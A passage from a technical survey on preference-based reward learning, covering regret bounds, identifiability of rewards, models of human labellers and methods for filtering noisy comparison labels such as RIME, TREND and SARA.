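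Their algorithm, PSPL, starts from $N$ recorded comparisons by such a labeller and continues with $K$ rounds of posterior sampling. Only the final policy's regret counts. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\, S^2 A H^3}{K}}, \qquad \delta_2 = 2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2} + e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4},$$

where $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the labeller's chance of picking the worse trajectory. With 20 recorded comparisons, $\sqrt{\delta_2}$ is about 0.16 for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.73 for $\gamma = 0.5$, so the recordings help much more when the labeller is good.

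This formula is hard to take literally for large problems, since $\delta_2$ doesn't depend on which states the recordings visit. Twenty pairs of trajectories can't show the best action in each of a million states. Agnihotri and colleagues write that poor coverage enters through $\gamma$, but their expression for $\gamma$ contains no count of visits.

The algorithm also needs to know $\beta$ and $\lambda$. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports simulations in which wrong values made PSPL perform worse, though it still beat the baselines. In Agnihotri and colleagues' experiments, PSPL had an advantage because one of the two baselines could not use the recorded comparisons.

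*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a limit on the total amount by which several sources deviate from the true preferences, but doesn't fix the form of each labeller's errors. Its upper and lower bounds on regret grow in the same way with this total, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence.

### States that the agent cannot see

These results all assume that the program knows the states in the trajectories. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a program that has only noisy observations. The program uses a learned model of the dynamics to estimate the probability of each hidden state, and computes the reward features from those estimates. The labels depend on the features that a perfect model would have produced, so the program learns from correct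 labels paired with slightly wrong features.

Their bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts, which up to constants and logarithms are

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} \;+\; \frac{H\epsilon_b}{\sqrt\zeta} \;+\; \sqrt\zeta .$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $\epsilon_b$ is the average error in the estimated state probabilities, and $\zeta$ is now the strength of a stabilising term in the analysis. More comparisons shrink only the part that contains $N$. With the paper's choice of $\zeta$, the rest scales as $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$, so halving it requires reducing $\epsilon_b$ to a quarter of its value.

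Like $1/\kappa$, $\rho$ is the smallest slope of the logistic link, and it falls exponentially as clips get longer. If doubling the clip length raises the largest possible margin from 2 to 4, achieving the same statistical error takes about 35 times as many comparisons, before counting the additional effect of the other terms.

Errors in the state estimate could also build up over time. To prevent this, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that

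$$(1-u)(4-3v) < 1,$$

where $u$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and $v$ is the corresponding overlap between observations. If $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.5$, the left side is 0.5, and errors accumulate to at most twice the error of one step. But an upright Walker and a fallen one have no next state in common, so $u = 0$ and the condition fails whatever the sensors are like. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic systems. Their theorem also stops at the reward weights and gives no bound on the regret of a policy trained with them.

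## What comparisons cannot determine, however many are collected

The regret bounds for fixed datasets shrink as comparisons accumulate because they assume that the labeller follows a known formula and that the data cover good behaviour. If either assumption fails, some errors can remain at any sample size. Even when both hold, different reward functions can predict the same answers, and whether their differences matter depends on the task.

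### Rewards that predict the same answers

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suppose that data are unlimited, so the program knows the exact probability of every answer. Even then, more than one reward function predicts these probabilities. This ambiguity is harmless if all these functions have the same best policy.

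*Potential shaping* is the best-known way to get from one such function to another. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for states where a run ends, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a run, almost all the added terms cancel, because $\Phi$ enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives at a state and with a minus sign when it leaves. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every run that starts in state $s_0$.

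Suppose a robot starts on the floor, can kneel, and finishes the run by standing. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 10 for kneeling and 0 for the other two states.

| Movement | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to kneeling | −1 | 8 |
| Kneeling to standing | 5 | −5 |
| Lying to standing | 2 | 2 |
| Kneeling to lying | 0 | −10 |

Kneeling and then standing returns $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$ under the original reward and $8 - 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$ under the changed one. Jumping straight up returns 2 under both. Under either reward, a labeller who compares these runs prefers kneeling first 82% of the time, and the best policy is the same. But an engineer who read the changed reward would probably conclude that the designers wanted kneeling and disliked standing.

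Comparisons of single movements would distinguish the two rewards. "Kneeling to standing" scores 6 points more than "lying to kneeling" under the original reward, but 13 points less under the changed one. The two rewards also stop being interchangeable if the discount changes. At $\gamma = 0.5$, jumping straight up scores higher under the original (2 against 1.5), while kneeling first scores higher under the changed one (5.5 against 2).

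Skalse and colleagues work out which changes each kind of comparison leaves open:

| Comparisons | Changes that leave the answers the same | Enough for the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless, segments | Multiplying by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless, whole runs | At least positive multiples, and shaping with equal $\Phi$ at all starting states | Not always |
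| Bradley-Terry, segments of any length | None | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry, whole runs | Shaping with equal $\Phi$ at all starting states | Yes |

Segment comparisons also cannot determine the reward of movements that cannot happen, and whole-run comparisons cannot determine the reward of movements that no run can reach. The Bradley-Terry rows assume a known temperature. If the temperature is unknown, the overall scale of the reward is unknown too, but this doesn't affect which policy is best.

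### Why errors carry information

Noisy answers determine more about the reward function than perfect ones. A perfect labeller's answers show only which segment is better, while under the Bradley-Terry model the frequency of mistakes also shows how much better it is.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which comparisons cannot determine the better action. A safe action earns 0 points. A risky one either wins 11 points or loses 10, with equal probability, so it is better on average, at 0.5 points. If winning were worth 9 points, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both cases, a perfect labeller who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so no number of these comparisons can show which action is better.

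A Bradley-Terry labeller would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. In principle, one could therefore distinguish the two cases from the answers, but only with a huge dataset, and only if human mistakes follow the logistic curve that far into its tail. Skalse and colleagues note that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

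A more practical remedy is to ask about gambles, for example whether the labeller prefers the safe result or a coin flip between the win and the loss. Noiseless answers to all such questions determine the reward up to scaling and shaping, which is enough to find the best policy.

### Constants and changed environments

In practice, the two segments in a comparison usually have the same length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step then raises both returns equally, so the labels can't reveal the constant. (Bradley-Terry comparisons determine it in the table above because they include segments of different lengths, even empty ones.)

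Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy when the agent can end a run early. In a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit, adding 2 means it gains 1 point per step instead, so the best policy is to stay in the maze forever. Knox and colleagues found that reward learning with the summed-return formula performed extremely badly in such tasks unless they added a fix. If all runs have the same length, the constant adds the same total to each and doesn't change which policy is best. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often fix the length.

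Moving the agent to a new environment creates a further problem. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong negative result for sources such as demonstrations, which reveal at most an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. For the leap that gains 4 points 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, a false reward function that assigns −10 to success and 6 to failure gives the same average of 1.2. On a better floor, where the leap succeeds 90% of the time, the average rises to 3.6 under the true reward function but falls to −8.4 under the false one.

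Segment comparisons avoid this ambiguity because the labeller sees whether the leap succeeded. But they provide no information about movements that were impossible in training. If the robot's foot cannot slip on a simulated floor, the labels do not determine the reward for slipping, and on a real floor the robot will act on whatever value the network produces.

### Labellers who judge by regret

These results assume that the labeller follows the formula the program uses. Knox and colleagues argue that people usually don't judge a segment by its summed reward. They propose regret instead, which contrastive preference learning later adopted. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would obtain from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and then following the best policy. With $\Lambda$ for the logistic function, the two formulas are

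$$P_{\text{return}} = \Lambda\big(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)\big), \qquad P_{\text{regret}} = \Lambda\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big),$$

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

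Regret therefore takes account of where a segment starts and ends as well as the reward along the way.

In the maze, two segments start five steps from the exit, where $V^* = -5$. The agent takes two steps towards the exit in the first segment and two steps away from it in the second. Both have a return of −2, so the first formula predicts an even split. The first segment ends at $V^* = -3$ and has zero regret, while the second ends at $V^* = -7$ and has a regret of 4. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first segment.

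The formulas can also rank the same two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. Summed reward favours the first clip because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, while the coming crash happens after the first clip ends.

Participants in the human study learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per step. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

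On answers not used to set the reward scale, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret formula, 0.62 for summed return and 0.69 for guessing. The typical probabilities assigned to the answers people gave were therefore about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 respectively, so regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which is more direct evidence that they look beyond summed reward.

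The choice of formula mattered most with few labels. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, regret-based learning produced near-optimal policies more often than learning from summed return. With about 180 or more, both always produced near-optimal policies, though regret usually scored slightly higher. The comparison somewhat favoured summed return, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, summed return did worse than random driving.

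Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the best policies, even without noise, because the segments with zero regret are exactly the optimal ones. This requires labellers who recognise optimal behaviour, which is easier for a small grid than for a robot's joint torques. The study's participants had learned the reward beforehand, so the results show how people apply a known objective. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that summed return remains popular partly because it makes learning a reward simpler, since computing regret requires the best policy for every candidate reward.

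*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed return. The formulas for the two have the same form, so the program learns the advantage $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ and treats it as a reward. If each action has only one possible outcome, the advantage equals the true reward after potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, so the best policy stays the same. The mistake becomes harmful if the environment changes. If someone locks a door that used to lead to the exit, the learned reward for walking into it is still zero, the highest possible value, and the agent may keep doing so.

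### How much a wrong model of the labeller matters

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from irrational behaviour with the harm from a wrong assumption about it. In simulations, programs that knew the type of irrationality often learned the reward well, while programs that wrongly assumed noisy rationality did much worse. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is out of range. A program that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. More demonstrations of the same kind would only support this conclusion.

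No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. For learning from demonstrations, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small model errors can cause large reward errors, but that under some conditions they cause only small ones. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual and assumed distributions over actions.

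The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards exceeds half the largest possible. This person's behaviour differs from the model only around the exact actions in the data. If one recorded angle is 10.3 degrees, the person has a narrow spike of probability there and follows the model at nearly every other angle. Every recorded action falls on such a spike, but the spikes are too narrow to add much to the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

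Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. In their positive result, the log-probability of every action, under both the actual and the assumed behaviour, must be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$, with curvature at least $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\bar D,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the inferred parameter vector, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and $\bar D$ is the average divergence over the states the person visits. With $c = 0.5$ and $\bar D = 0.01$, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit.

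Roughly, the condition means that as the reward for one thing keeps rising, an action that has become less attractive never becomes attractive again. Many ordinary choices satisfy it, but a simple navigation task in the paper does not. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, small divergences did not lead to large errors in the reward, including when the researchers estimated the bias from real human play.

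This is encouraging for people who behave almost as the program assumes, but neither theorem directly covers comparisons. The negative construction needs a narrow spike, which can't exist among only two possible answers, so it doesn't carry over to comparisons as it stands. The positive bound also assumes that the reward is identifiable, and it limits the error in the reward parameters but not the regret of a policy. When labellers can't see an important difference at all, the divergence is large and the bound allows a large error.

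### Near-ties and hidden differences look the same

A labeller's attention can vary from one pair to another. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with the formula

$$\ln\frac{P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)}{P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in value. The *attention multiplier* $\beta \ge 0$ measures how much of this difference reaches the answer. The *default* $\eta$ covers influences unrelated to $\Delta$, such as a habit of choosing the left clip or a liking for smooth video. The formula draws on an economic theory in which people pay a cost for information, and $\beta$ is smaller when the relevant information is more expensive to obtain.

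If raters have no default answer, the log odds that they favour the better clip are $\beta\Delta$. A near-tie with $\Delta = 0.2$ and full attention ($\beta = 1$) has log odds of 0.2, so 55% of answers favour the better clip. A hidden difference with $\Delta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same log odds and percentage. Collecting a million answers would give a very precise estimate of that percentage but would not distinguish the two cases.

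Defaults can make labellers confidently wrong. Suppose the robot hand that only appears to hold an object is truly worse by 3 points, attention to depth is 0.1, and the convincing picture adds a default of 2 in its favour. The log odds of choosing it are $2 - 0.3 = 1.7$, so about 85% of labellers choose the hand that isn't holding anything.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the fitted rewards shrink but keep their order. Uneven attention can change the order, as Xing shows with three items whose true values are $A = 2$, $B = 1$ and $C = 0$. The table uses one particular scale for the attention multipliers.

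| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

The majority picks the correct item in every pair. But a reward model gives each item a single score, so its margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. The log odds for A and B and for B and C add up to 1.2, while the log odds for A and C are only 0.2.

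The fit has to spread this discrepancy of 1.0 over the three pairs, and with equal numbers of comparisons, each margin shifts by about a third. The margin of A over C rises from 0.2 to about 0.53, the margin of B over C falls from 1.0 to about 0.67, and the margin of A over B falls from 0.2 to about −0.13. Solving the logistic equations exactly gives scores of 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, so the program ranks B first. More comparisons in the same proportions reduce the uncertainty in these scores but don't change them.

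A Bradley-Terry reward fits the data exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of pairs, so an engineer could detect a misfit by checking these sums. But passing this test doesn't prove that the reward is right. If labellers give each robot a bonus for its height, for example, the bonuses cancel around every loop and become part of the learned reward.

A more flexible model does not solve the problem either. Xing proves that if the defaults are free, any candidate reward, with any attention multipliers, can reproduce the observed probabilities. Even with no defaults, any reward that agrees with the three majorities fits the data. For example, values of 10, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0 if attention is lower on the two pairs that include A.

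### What this means for confidence weights

A confidence measure that comes only from the labels cannot distinguish near-ties from hidden differences, because both produce split votes and small predicted margins. Reducing the weight of split votes can then make the ranking worse. In the three-item example, giving the two 55% pairs a weight of 0.2 changes the fitted scores to 0.66 for A and 0.89 for B, so B's lead grows from 0.11 to 0.24. The fit stays close to the votes on the heavily weighted pair, and most of the discrepancy falls on the other two. Weights that depend only on the pair don't bias a fit when some reward explains all the answers, but no reward explains them all in this example.

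Multiplying the margin of each pair by its attention multiplier would recover the correct values. The multiplier resembles the trust parameter in TriTrust-PBRL, but it belongs to a pair instead of a labeller. The program needs restrictions or outside information to learn these multipliers, because almost any reward would fit the labels if the multipliers could take any value. Experimenters could, for example, show some evenly split pairs again with more time or a second camera angle. If the answers stay close to even, the clips are more likely to be a near-tie. If the answers move strongly to one side, labellers probably missed something the first time.

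Low attention also makes labels less informative. One answer carries Fisher information of $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ about the true difference, where $p$ is the choice probability, so an evenly split pair at $\beta = 0.1$ needs 100 times as many labels for the same precision as one at full attention ($\beta = 1$). Under Xing's lower bound, telling a difference of +2 from one of −2 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 82 labels at $\beta = 0.1$ and at least two at $\beta = 1$.

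Xing tested parts of the model on chatbot votes and perceptual judgements, not on comparisons of trajectories. The first dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistency around loops made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance ($p = 0.008$). The evidence weakened when ties counted as half a vote for each side. The misfit was also small, and it may have a cause other than uneven attention, since the votes came from different people answering different prompts.

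In the other dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in closeness affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits.

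The experiment supports using response times as extra evidence about preference strength. It doesn't show that they can separate near-ties from hidden differences, because every difference was visible on the screen. Someone who misses a hidden difference might deliberate for a long time, or might answer at once because there seems to be nothing to look for.

### Low error and a bad policy

The trained agent can behave badly even when the labeller is reliable and the reward model fits the data accurately. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that, for any fixed average error above zero, a reward model can achieve that error on some realistic data distributions and still produce a policy with high regret.

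The construction requires a bad policy whose behaviour is rare in the data. Suppose 99.5% of recorded runs show a robot walking and 0.5% show it sliding on its front. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and the true reward per step is 0.8 for walking and 0 for sliding. The reward model gives walking the correct reward but gives sliding a reward of 1 per step.

The average error per step is only 0.005. If testers draw pairs of runs at random, about 1% include a sliding robot, so the model ranks at least 99% of the pairs the same way as the true reward. But the agent chooses its own behaviour, and the learned reward gives 1,000 points for a run of sliding and 800 for a run of walking, so the agent slides and earns a true return of zero.

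Enough extra labels on the sliding runs would correct this model. The theorem is about what a low average error lets us conclude, and here even 99% accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule out that training on the learned reward produces the worst possible policy. A test set with many sliding robots would expose the error, but whoever builds it has to know to test for sliding.

The guarantee in the other direction requires data that cover everything the agent could do. If every combination of state and action makes up at least a fraction $p_{\min}$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means that the error on any one combination is at most $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. Over $H$ steps, the predicted return of any policy is then wrong by at most $H\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. The learned policy and the best policy can each be misjudged by this amount, so

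$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2H\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

For a fixed dataset with full coverage, a low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but the error needed can be extremely small. With a million combinations of state and action, $p_{\min}$ is at most one in a million. Guaranteeing regret below 80 points in a 1,000-step run then requires an average error below 0.00000004.

Many methods penalise the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's runs and the recorded ones. The best policy under the learned reward then multiplies each run's recorded probability by $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$, where $\hat R$ is the run's predicted return, and rescales the results to add up to one. Sliding has a false advantage of 200 points,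 so the robot slides in about 4% of runs at $\lambda = 100$ and in 99% at $\lambda = 20$. A stronger penalty reduces this risk, but it has exactly the same effect on an equally rare gait that really is 200 points better.

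## Experiments with simulated labellers

The proofs show that wrong labels and rare behaviours can ruin a policy, but they don't show how often this happens. Experiments on this usually replace the person with a program, called a *simulated labeller*. It computes both segments' returns from the benchmark's programmed reward, picks the segment with the higher return, and adds errors according to a rule.

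Researchers simulate labellers mainly because human labelling takes too much time. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 80,000 comparisons for a single run of a hammering task with many wrong labels. One such run would need 67 to 111 hours of human labelling at the three to five seconds people took per answer in 2017. Every run also needs new answers because each agent produces its own clips. A simulated labeller also lets experimenters set the error rate and check which labels are wrong.

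A drawback of simulated labellers is that the programmed reward is, by definition, the intended objective. The experiment includes labellers who want something else, or who can't see contact forces, only if someone writes a rule to simulate them.

### The labellers of B-Pref

The most common rules come from B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues published in 2021.

| Labeller | How it answers |
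|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the segment with the higher return |
| Mistake | Reverses the oracle's answer with a fixed probability |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both returns are low |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight than earlier ones |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities |

The thresholds for "low" and "close" depend on the current agent and are usually a tenth of its average return per segment. If a 1,000-step run earns 600 points, a 50-step segment earns about 30, so the equal labeller declares a tie whenever two segments differ by less than 3 points.

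The mistake labeller errs at a constant rate, which is uniform noise. The stochastic labeller makes most of its errors on near-ties, where the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for them. The myopic labeller comes closest to having a mistaken goal, since it consistently prefers a strong finish to good overall performance. All six labellers calculate their labels from the full programmed reward, so none of them misses a hidden difference between behaviours.

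B-Pref's best-known finding is that reversing 10% of the labels can severely reduce an agent's performance. B-Pref tested the methods of 2021, and the damage varies a lot between tasks. Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE with perfect labels and with 10% of labels reversed. Out of a maximum of 1,000 per episode, the errors lowered its average return from 877 to 749 on the Walker and from 620 to 292 on the four-legged Quadruped. Success at pressing a button fell only from 100% to 93%, and success at hammering stayed at about 37%.

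### How RIME filters labels

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. It relies on an observation from earlier work on deep learning that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Early in training, a label with a large loss is therefore more likely to be wrong.

For a label of 0 or 1, the loss is $-\ln P_{\text{label}}$, where $P_{\text{label}}$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded answer. (Cheng and colleagues describe the filter in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between label and prediction, which is the same number for such labels.) Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a reversed label has a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least

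$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and reversed labels have losses of at least 2.35, so any threshold between these values separates them perfectly. The gap shrinks as $\rho$ grows and disappears at $\rho = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the guarantee is useful only once the reward model assigns every correct label a probability above one half. A few near-ties or unfamiliar clips are enough to prevent that.

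In practice, the program keeps every label whose loss is below

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t\, s,$$

where $\rho$ is now the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term allows for *distribution shift*. As the agent improves, the labeller sees behaviour that is new to the reward model, and even correct labels can then have large losses. These losses increase $s$ and so raise the threshold.

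With 30% label errors, RIME's threshold ended at about 0.97 on the Walker and 0.71 on the button task. At these thresholds, RIME keeps a label if its reward model gives it a probability above 0.38 on the Walker and 0.49 on the button task. Late in training, RIME therefore fits mostly labels that its reward model already predicts. This risks bias, as does any weighting that depends on the label.

When the loss exceeds $3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$, meaning the model gives the label a probability below 0.001, the program reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. It leaves out labels whose loss falls between the two thresholds. The program reapplies the thresholds at each update, so a label left out early can be used later.

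Mistakes in the first selections can lead to more mistakes later, so RIME also gives the reward model a *warm start*. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, RIME trains the reward model to predict the temporary reward for novelty. The reward then changes less abruptly when the first labels arrive, and the agent keeps more of what it learned while exploring. The first filtering decisions therefore depend on a reward for novelty, which Cheng and colleagues expected to be a better starting point than random weights, even though novelty isn't the task.

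### What RIME achieved under uniform noise

Apart from a small trial with students, the evidence for RIME comes from simulated labellers. Cheng and colleagues used three locomotion tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks (pressing a button, sweeping a ball into a hole and hammering). In their main experiments, they reversed labels at five error rates, up to 30%, and ran each method ten times. On four of the tasks, they also compared RIME with general methods for handling noisy labels at a 30% error rate.

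| Method | Walker return | Quadruped return | Button success | Hammer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE without the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing replaces every 1 with 0.95 and every 0 with 0.05. It is the wrong correction for uniform noise, which already makes preferences look weaker than they are. If the true preference is certain and 30% of labels flip, a plain fit gives a margin of 0.85, and smoothing reduces it further, to 0.75.

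The third method drops a growing share of the labels with the highest loss, up to 30%, which happened to equal the true error rate. It came close to RIME on the Quadruped and the button task, so any filtering by loss may account for much of the improvement there. The comparison did not include the simplest correction, putting a known error rate into the loss formula.

On the Cheetah, RIME had no advantage over PEBBLE. Its return, averaged over the five error rates, was 602, against 605 for PEBBLE. On the other five tasks, RIME's averages were clearly higher, for example 838 against 692 on the Walker and 52% against 19% at sweeping.

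These averages combine results from different numbers of labels. Cheng and colleagues doubled the labels on every task once the error rate reached 20%, and quadrupled them for hammering at 30%. RIME's filter discards data, so it needs more labels to begin with. On the Walker, its return with 500 labels fell from 909 at 10% errors to 493 at 30%, and another 500 labels raised the return at 30% to 741. With the smaller numbers of labels at 30% errors, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on two of the four tasks that they tested. On the Quadruped, RIME's return was 117 and PEBBLE's was 125. At hammering, RIME's success rate was 2% and PEBBLE's was 16%.

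The method's two parts, the thresholds and the warm start, also depend on each other. On the Walker task with 30% errors, PEBBLE's score rose from 431 to only 457 with the two thresholds and 483 with the warm start, but it reached 741 with both. On the button task, which used 20,000 labels instead of 1,000, the thresholds produced most of the improvement. They raised success from 22% to 65% on their own, while the warm start alone raised it to 26%.

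The return of 741 may slightly overstate RIME's performance. Cheng and colleagues tested different settings for RIME on this same task, with the same number of labels and the same error rate, and most of the settings they adopted were the ones that performed best in those tests. When they replaced the moving threshold with fixed ones, the best return was 468. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave a return of only 98, probably because a reward model that still predicts even odds has a loss of 0.69 on every label, so RIME rejects them all.

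Some of RIME's improvement over PEBBLE does not come from detecting errors. With a perfect labeller, which gives no wrong labels, RIME scored 959 on the Walker and PEBBLE scored 877. The warm start is the most likely reason. With the myopic labeller, the scores were 952 and 763.

With 10,000 labels on the Walker, RIME scored 555 when 40% of the labels were wrong, 313 at 45% and 217 at 50%. At 50%, the labels contain no information about the task, so a Walker return of around 200 is not evidence, in other experiments too, that the agent learned from its labels.

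### Three models that select labels for each other

A reward model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, address this by training three reward models that choose labels for one another:

1. Each model computes its loss on every comparison in a batch.
2. It selects the 60% with the smallest losses.
3. Model 1 passes its selection to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1.
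4. Each model trains on the comparisons that it receives.

The models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they are less likely to make the same random mistakes.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy first learns to copy them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. In later training, demonstrations make up a quarter to a half of each batch, and an extra loss term keeps the policy close to the expert's actions.

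Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each and 20% to 40% of labels reversed at random. With 40% reversed, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. PEBBLE and RIME received the same demonstrations but on average reached about half of TREND's success rate or failed completely, so the demonstrations alone don't explain TREND's advantage.

On the button task with 40% label errors, PEBBLE failed, exchanging labels alone reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. On the hammering task, models that kept their own selections did worse than models that exchanged them, but still better than PEBBLE.

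The exchange removes only part of the noise. On the hammering task with 40% errors, the models selected 60% of the labels, and about 80% of those were correct. Out of every 100 labels, they therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discarded about 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. The 60% selection rate matches the share of correct labels at this error rate. With 20% errors, the same rate would discard at least 20 correct labels in every 100. Huang and colleagues found that the method tolerated moderate changes to the rate, but they recommend setting it near the share of correct labels, so users need an estimate of that share.

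This arrangement is well suited to randomly reversed labels, because nothing in the clips would lead all three models to learn the same wrong label. If a labeller consistently preferred taller robots, however, all three could learn the same error.

### Rewarding similarity to preferred behaviour

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) presented SARA, a method for fixed datasets, in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*. Instead of fitting individual comparisons, SARA collects the winners from all labelled pairs in one set and the losers in another. One network turns each segment into a vector, and a second combines the vectors for a group of segments into one. Training randomly divides each set into two halves, pulls the vectors for halves of the same set together, and pushes the vectors for winners and losers apart.

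After training, the program computes one vector $z^*$ for all the winners. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*),$$

where $z_t$ is the vector for the trajectory up to that step. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Since $z^*$ summarises the whole set, a few losing segments among the winners should have little effect on it.

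This gain in stability comes with some loss of information. A mediocre segment that beat a terrible one counts as a winner just as an excellent segment does. The reward also measures resemblance to the winners, so it gives the agent no clear reason to outperform them.

Rajaram and colleagues started with existing sets of 100 to 500 comparisons labelled by people and reversed a further 0% to 40% of the labels at random. Their tests covered six datasets of simulated walking, hopping and kitchen tasks, with eight runs each. They compared SARA with the Preference Transformer, with a version of it that drops high-loss labels, and with DPPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. Averaging their results over the six datasets gives these scores:

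| Added errors | Preference Transformer | Without high-loss labels | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 68 | 78 |
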